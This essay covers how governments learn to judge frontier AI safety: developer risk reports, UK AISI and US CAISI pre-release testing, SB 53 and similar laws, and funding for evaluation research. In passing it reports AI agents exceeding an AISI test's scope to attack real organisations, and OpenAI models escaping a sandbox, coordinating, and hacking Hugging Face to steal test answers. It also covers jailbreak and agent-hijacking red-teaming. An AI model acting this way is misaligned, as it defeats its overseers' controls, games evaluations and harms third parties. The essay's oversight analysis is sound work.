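Few other companies publish anything as extensive. The same Redwood Research post compared Anthropic's Mythos report with documents from four competitors. Meta's report on Muse Spark came closest, because it combined the evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contained a good deal of relevant evidence, including on monitoring, but no comparable analysis. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 had no substantive analysis of this risk. DeepMind's staff had some practice from the scheming case, but the company had not regularly published such arguments with new models. Anthropic therefore has most of the experience of writing regular risk reports, and its competitors may not be able to learn the skill by reading them.

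### The 80-person trial again

Suppose the developer in the worked example had published a sketch before running its trial. A sketch that said only that "a controlled trial will show no harmful effect" would have taught its staff very little. AISI asks authors to go into detail, even if they have to guess, so that readers can look for flaws. If the developer had specified 40 people per group and a largest harmless effect of 10 percentage points, any reader who knew the method could have done the arithmetic. The developer would then have learned, before recruiting anyone, that the trial would fail even if exactly four people succeeded in each group, because the 90% interval for the difference would reach about +11 points.

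How well readers can check a risk report depends on how much the company publishes. They can find the flaw in a few minutes if the report shows how many novices succeeded in each group, but not if it gives only the developer's conclusion. Anthropic promises to minimize redactions and disclose each one, but it reserves the right to remove commercial secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. Trials that test whether a model helps people make biological weapons are likely to contain such details.

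People who write a safety case sketch practise setting an objective, building the argument and working out which evidence to collect. Those who write a risk report also have to weigh disappointing results and revise the assessment when a test stops working. Readers of either can practise checking the logic and judging whether the evidence is strong enough, but they usually can't rerun a test or demand a missing number. thezvi found several of Anthropic's claims about its training hard to evaluate from outside.

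Readers also never have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because at Anthropic the chief executive and a colleague make that decision. An official who studied every sketch and risk report could become good at spotting weak trials and still never have told a company that 40 people per group is too few, or responded to its reply.

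## Learning by testing models under government agreements

Officials who test a model themselves can collect numbers that a developer's report leaves out, and sometimes learn things the developer didn't know. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because of other security measures. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one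 business day.

Before this test, a developer might have argued in a safety case that the product's design made such flaws harmless. A reviewer who only read the document would have had little reason to object, since CAISI's own experts believed the same thing until they tried the attack. Someone who has made this mistake will probably ask harder questions when a developer next claims that one safeguard makes up for a weakness in another.

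### What each side provides

The developer first gives the testers a model, usually before releasing it. CAISI frequently receives versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers need these versions because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it.

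UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes what the institute needs from developers. AISI asked for a "helpful only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. It also wanted to talk regularly with developers' evaluators, including about their internal results. In 2025, OpenAI went further by giving AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users.

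Each institute's own staff do most of the testing. People from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The US agreements also allow testing in classified settings. That could help evaluators choose tests, because working out how an attacker might use a model often requires secret information about who the attackers are and what they can already do.

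Testers rarely have long to examine a model. In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results were worrying, staff would spend another week or two trying harder to draw out the model's abilities. The most intensive tier, with expert red teams and sometimes trials on human participants, could take several weeks. To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts its report before it receives the model, so staff have to decide early what the results could show.

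The testers then report to the developer, before release if possible, but keep some of their methods private. AISI wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests. A developer that had the questions could train its next model on them. Each institute has published some of its results.

### From two US agreements to five

Britain was the first to test models under such agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to government testing, and within a few months UK AISI had tested a model before its release. AISI's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

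In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, covering tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

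CAISI's count of 40 evaluations is hard to compare with AISI's count of 30 systems, because a single system can go through several evaluations. Neither count distinguishes a few days of automated questions from months of work with a developer's engineers.

### The joint test of o1

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the method in unusual detail.

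Each institute ran its own tests of o1's abilities in cyberattack, biology and software development, and compared the results with those of four earlier models. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might hide what o1 could do. They found that the early version they had received often made mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers, so they adjusted the prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. Then they ran all the tests, fixed more faults on the practice set, and ran everything again. A team that skipped these checks could have mistaken a formatting bug for a lack of ability and used that false evidence in an inability argument.

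For its cyber test, the US institute used 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions and gave the model ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read transcripts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the puzzles were. The figures below come from the technical report and NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

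| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking puzzles solved within ten attempts | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks for an apprentice | UK | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

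On the hacking puzzles, o1 solved 18 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes' formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for each score, so the error bars overlap. But the models attempted the same puzzles, and o1 solved every one that any comparison model solved. The evidence for its lead over the best of them is therefore stronger than the overlapping error bars suggest, although the lead is only four puzzles, three of which were about cryptography.

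The apprentice row has two figures for o1 because o1 is level with the best comparison model in the technical report but ten points behind it in the summary. Outside readers can't tell which figure is right, but they can see the discrepancy and ask about it, which they couldn't have done if the institutes had published only one document.

The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before o1's release. NIST's summary mentions no changes that OpenAI made in response, and there may have been little to change, since o1 mostly performed about as well as models already on sale. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the tests but not their results. The institutes warned readers not to treat the findings as an indication of whether o1 was safe or appropriate to release.

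### Tests that changed a product

Later tests had clearer effects. From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past them. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed how its products were set up, enforced its rules differently, or retrained the classifiers that detect misuse. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off many warnings while developing it.

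OpenAI chose which successes to describe, so its account is probably flattering. But the contrast with the o1 test makes sense, because AISI gave OpenAI's engineers specific faults to fix, whereas the o1 scores mainly measured the model's capabilities. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can achieve more than a single test before release.

The officials also learned from their own mistakes. In July 2026 AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 3 August AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the scope of the test. It then published a report on the incident, changed its security and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. Testing models carries a danger that reading safety cases does not, but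 officials who have seen a model get past their own precautions should be better at judging a developer's claim that it can contain one.

### Judging more than the evidence

Suppose the developer in the worked example gives its model to AISI and claims, based on the 80-person trial, that the model doesn't help novices. AISI's staff would want to know which version the novices used. If it was the public one, some of the 34 who failed with the model's help may have failed because it refused to answer. Someone reading only the safety case could ask about this, but AISI's staff could also switch off the safeguards and try the stand-in task themselves within days. If the model then guided them through it competently, the inability argument would be much weaker, whatever the trial's confidence interval.

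Repeating the trial would be less useful, because AISI would have only weeks to test the hundreds of people that a proper trial needs. If it tested another 80 people and they succeeded at the same rates as the first 80, the 90% interval for the combined data would still reach about +14 points, above the 10-point limit. Staff who had planned their own trials would probably have done this calculation before and would recognise the same weakness in a developer's trial.

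They would have had less practice in deciding whether 10 points was the right limit. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it could not turn test results into estimates of risk without detailed models of how harm would occur. It had begun to build these models and to identify capabilities that should trigger action, and it hoped eventually to specify in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold. This comes close to building a safety case's argument. AISI staff have also written safety case sketches, and in May 2025 the institute published an example safety case showing how safeguard tests could support a claim about misuse. An institute that both tests models and writes safety cases has a good chance of connecting the two.

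This is harder to say of CAISI, whose May 2026 announcement covers access to models, shared information and research but doesn't mention reviewing developers' safety arguments. Testing alone would leave large gaps. For example, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case would not have found its vague terms by testing Gemini.

Testing gives officials even less practice in deciding what risk is acceptable. UK AISI thought the science was too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. In a February account of AISI's plans, the trade association techUK (2024) stressed that the institute was not a regulator and that its results were early warnings, not approval.

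The US government made such a decision in June 2026, when it used export controls to block two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and its testers may have understood the models better than anyone else in government. That understanding was most useful for a decision like this, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. The decision came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. AISI seems better placed to influence such decisions, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

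### Secrecy and turnover

A further objection is that only the people who run unpublished tests learn from them. The UK institute withheld its biology results for o1. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while it implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had still not resumed publication in November. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In a letter to two White House officials, he argued that open findings help other researchers and noted that CAISI had publicly warned of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

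Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how AISI defeated a safeguard, or a list of the laboratory problems a model solves well, could help the next attacker. Companies would also be reluctant to hand over unreleased models if their secrets might leak. AISI gives code names to companies and tests, and lets only named staff see each project. Secrecy also protects the tests themselves, because developers could prepare their models for any test whose details became public.

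These reasons justify withholding details, but not everything. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined results from many systems and omitted the details of high-risk tasks. It still reported that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and that two models released six months apart differed fortyfold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. However, readers couldn't use the combined results to check one developer's safety case. In July 2026, after the pause on CAISI's own reports, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so at least some of CAISI's work was still suitable for publication. Outsiders also need to see enough to catch the testers' mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised this concern about the classified process created by the executive order,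 in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

Secrecy does more damage when staff keep leaving, because new staff cannot read what their predecessors learned unless someone kept good records. CAISI has a small budget and has had a turbulent two years. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to reports of a plan to dismiss about 500 probationary employees at NIST, including staff at the AI institute. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior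 officials to the White House.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer includes a government loan and puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a little over one-sixth of AISI's. These figures imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

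Some people think that moving CAISI's officials closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. The move might also give people who have tested models a say in what the government does about them. But those officials would presumably have less time for testing, and new recruits would have to learn the work from whoever remained. The recruits could learn a good deal about testing from the published report on o1, including how the testers dealt with a faulty early version. To learn from CAISI's unpublished evaluations, they would need access to the files and, ideally, a colleague who remembered why the testers made their choices.

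## Learning from transparency-report laws

A transparency-report law requires the developer to publish its own account of each new model, but no official has to approve the account or the model. Most of what CAISI's testers have learned, by contrast, is in files that few people can open.

### Facts without a verdict

A transparency-report law can require facts without requiring an argument, whereas a safety case mandate would require a conclusion from each developer even if its only purpose were to collect information. A legislature could make the developer in the worked example publish the size of its trial and the number of novices who succeeded in each group, and leave readers to interpret the results. The developer would not have to claim that its model is safe, so its staff would have less reason to look only for supporting evidence, which was Leveson's worry about safety cases. The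 law could also take effect before the state had officials who can judge every kind of safety argument. Nobody could sign off a weak safety argument in a meeting, as happened with the Nimrod, because the law would not require one.

Publication also opens a report to readers a regulator would not think to hire. A statistician could object to the size of the trial, a biologist could object to the choice of stand-in task, and a rival developer could avoid both mistakes.

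*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Transparency-report laws are meant to ease this problem by producing evidence for later decisions. California took this approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which described its principles as rooted in an ethos of "trust but verify". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

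### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and has extra duties.

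A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and handles the risks of using its own models internally. The developer may change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

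Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many companies already published test results that way, so the more thorough ones may have had little to change.

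Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries stay confidential. The duty covers only assessments a developer carries out, so one that assesses less has less to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements for the assessment rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly.

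Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

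Developers may redact trade secrets from published documents, along with information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if released. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

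An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have done more to check developers' claims. It required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A draft of SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists other late concessions. The maximum penalty was reduced from $10 million, some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm, and risk assessments for internal models would no longer be public. The attorney general also lost the power to issue regulations, as the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told colleagues in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. That left developers largely free to decide what a "summary" contains. Another California Assembly analysis says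 the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

### New York and the European Union

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covered models that had passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to SB 53 in many respects. The law now defines large developers as those above a revenue threshold, as California's does.

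The main difference for learning is that, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules. Depending on how far that power reaches, the office could tell developers what a useful summary of a trial contains without new legislation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any required reports.

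The European Union comes closer to requiring a safety case. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a "model report", normally before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, state its safety margins and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also describe its evaluations and supply random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

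This effectively requires developers to make a safety argument. The office's staff can practise nearly everything a safety case reviewer does, including judging whether a developer has accepted too much risk. The public gets a summary at most, so outside statisticians and biologists can review little of the argument. Governments elsewhere may see a little more. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

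### The first alleged breach

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with the model's safety report and accused the company of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level of risk, in case the model deceived its developer or sabotaged safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

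OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

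OpenAI's defence was a small inability argument, and it became public even though SB 53 did not require a safety case. Outsiders got to practise one part of a reviewer's job, checking whether a developer's evidence meets the conditions the developer set. OpenAI also had a reason to write the next version of its framework more carefully. But nobody outside the company could rerun the autonomy tests, so the dispute stopped where a reviewer would have asked for them. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

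Other readers have used the published documents in similar ways. *Silent Revision* (2026) aims to measure undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development in certain circumstances, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 does not forbid such changes. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor, since developers must adopt a safety plan and be honest about it but can choose the plan and change it as needed.

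### The incident that nobody had to report

The reporting rules did worse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board that some of them were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

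It is unclear whether the official was right. The law excludes incidents during safety tests only if the tests were designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, though KQED's reporter thought the exclusion applied. Arnold and Llerena think the incident may have fallen outside the exclusion and may have involved deception. They consider the last condition for reporting the hardest to meet, since an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls well short of mass death or $1 billion in damage. More broadly, they object that a developer must know whether a model was deceptive, and how much the danger has grown, before it has to report anything, when reports are meant to help people find these things out. Illinois and New York use the same definition.

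The public therefore learned about the incident mostly through voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its own account and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Even a complete SB 53 incident report would have contained much less information, because the official form requires only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

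State officials then started asking questions by other means. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and in a letter signed by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. After the hack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026).

### Who reads the filings

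Nobody in California's government has the job of reviewing the safety argument in a transparency report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but it has no such provision for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because the most capable models are usually used inside companies first and states often lack the expertise to judge the risks alone.

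The office is an emergency agency, and the official who testified about the hack was deputy director of its homeland security division. It has begun to recruit from the field. Michael Chen, one of Singer's co-authors, joined the office after working on *Trust but Verify* at Oxford. One such hire could greatly improve the office's understanding of a quarterly summary, but there is little public evidence of how many colleagues share the work or what they do with the documents. The office's first annual report on incidents, with companies' names removed, is due in January 2027.

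Legislators can at least question developers in person. At the August hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI's witness declined to say whether the hack legally counted as a loss of control while the company was still investigating. Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in her company's recent security incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested that the threshold might be too high. The committee might never have learned this from a transparency report, even a correctly completed one, because developers have no duty to publish one for a model below the threshold.

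### The 80-person trial in a published report

If the developer in the worked example has all the duties of a large company, its transparency report could state that a controlled trial found no significant improvement in novices' success. That statement summarizes an assessment and its result, which appears to be all that SB 53 requires.

A more forthcoming developer might add that 10% of the novices succeeded without the model and 15% with it. A careful reader could then work out that each group had fewer than about 335 people, because a five-point difference would have been significant in a larger trial. But each group could still have had 40 people or 300. The real trial failed an equivalence test with a 10-point limit. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, it would have passed, because the 90% interval for the difference would have reached only about +9 points. The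 developer's description would fit either trial, so readers couldn't tell a good trial from a bad one.

The missing number is hard to get. SB 53 requires the developer to give people a way to contact it, but not to reply. The rule about keeping redacted text doesn't obviously help, because a figure that was never in the document was not redacted. The attorney general could sue over a misleading statement, but "no significant improvement" is true, and the developer may sincerely believe that it is reassuring. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, but someone who only thought the trial was too small might not qualify.

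This limits how much readers can learn. Some will become suspicious of any trial reported without its size, which is a good habit. But they will be just as suspicious of the trial with 300 people per group, and will never find out that they were wrong about it. An official at the EU's AI Office could ask for the trial's size, see the developer's reason for choosing a 10-point limit and learn whether the suspicion was justified. California's readers are more numerous, but in this example none of them has the data.

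### Weak mandated documents by another name?

One answer is that transparency reports are the weak mandated documents that critics of early safety cases fear. They have no required standard of evidence, and a company can satisfy the law with a system card it would have written anyway. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes a longer list of disclosures, acknowledges that developers could treat any such standard as a maximum. Felix Moses complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that developers still write most of the disclosures themselves and that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats. A required report may also reassure people more than a voluntary one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and SB 53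 also has a size threshold.

The opposite answer is that a weak safety case does most harm when somebody treats its conclusion as permission, and a transparency report can't give anyone permission. When a developer publishes a poor report, no official has approved it. Critics can point out its omissions, as they did with OpenAI's in February, and false statements carry a penalty. SB 53's own failures have been visible too. In September, after the Hugging Face hack, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). OpenAI's voluntary account of the hack contributed more to that than anything filed under SB 53, though the law did give legislators a definition they could judge inadequate.

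The usefulness of a transparency report depends on what it contains. If a report says that 4 of 40 novices succeeded without the model and 6 of 40 with it, readers can use those figures against the developer. A statement that the model is below the threshold for catastrophic risk gives the conclusion of a safety case without the argument, which makes it harder to criticise than a bad argument. SB 53 allows developers to publish such conclusions with very little data. A legislature could easily improve this by requiring developers to report, for each trial, the size of the groups, the number of successes, the version of the model and the largest effect they would have regarded as harmless. Developers would still not have to argue that their models are safe. If publishing a figure would help an attacker, the developer could give it to the state instead.

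California now seems likely to go beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that the state write baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and widen incident reporting. Independent testers could ask for the group sizes. According to Moses, California's two new laws on auditing do not, for now, require any developer to hire an auditor. One creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other creates a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029.

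## Paying for evaluation research

The auditors on California's new register will need methods for checking a developer's evidence, and practice in using them. Governments, companies and philanthropists can pay for both without requiring anyone to write a safety document. Once somebody has worked out how to run a good novice trial, every developer can copy the design, and every reviewer can ask developers that don't use it to explain why.

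The virus-construction trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, according to the account published by METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and $2.9 million for another. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. According to the same account, the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of talent, especially people who can organise something this complicated. Funders can ease that shortage only slowly, by paying people while they learn. Two of the trial's authors are now mentors at MATS, a research training programme, as MATS's *Active Site* describes.

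### Where the money comes from

One of the largest programmes pays for alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications, so the fund rejected more than nine in ten. Either most proposals were weak or alignment research is shorter of money than large trials are.

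Several AI companies contribute to the project. In February 2026, UK ministers announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that OpenAI was providing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and promised a second round that summer. AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

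AISI also funds smaller projects. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security. Another 20 projects share about £4 million to study what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other essential systems depend on AI, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. In October the government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

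Grants take up staff time at AISI, because its researchers help applicants improve their proposals and meet grantees regularly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and it must not overstretch them. But half a day a month on each of 60 projects would occupy only about one and a half full-time people, and AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

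Britain also hopes to build a commercial market for checking AI systems. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, over 524 companies work in AI assurance, but independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The government created an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists the fund as active. The National Physical Laboratory will lead a new Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of government money. Horton's *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) calls the centre a central pillar of the fund. If the centre's money comes out of the £11 million, £500,000 remains for other projects.

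AI companies jointly fund evaluation research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies and several philanthropists have put just over $10 million into a fund for independent research, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the fund announced grants of more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its earlier grants produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving problems in virus research, and about 1,000 prompts for testing models on bacterial threats. The forum also paid for the Hong trial together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

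Philanthropists also support the field directly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identified Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as the largest of them. Evaluators could use much more funding. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The total, about $15 million, is more than the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023.

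### A standard for reporting tests

Some of this work has given reviewers better questions to ask. Staff at METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and SecureBio, which made the virology test, worked with other researchers to write a standard for how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has 28 criteria in six groups.

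Under the standard, a developer explains which threat a test concerns and which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also say whether it chose those scores before running the test. It reports the number and type of questions, how it graded the answers, which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on. The results should include a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance. The developer also says what would prove its conclusion wrong, how long its staff had to interpret the results and whether they disagreed. It can leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report.

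*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows what a reviewer can do with such information. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the virology test, the same as the older o1, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommended one only afterwards. But the case shows why a reviewer should ask whether a test was too easy to reveal an improvement.

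The same researchers looked at Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. They added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report they examined from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the developers gave an example question, for instance, or said what result would have changed its conclusions.

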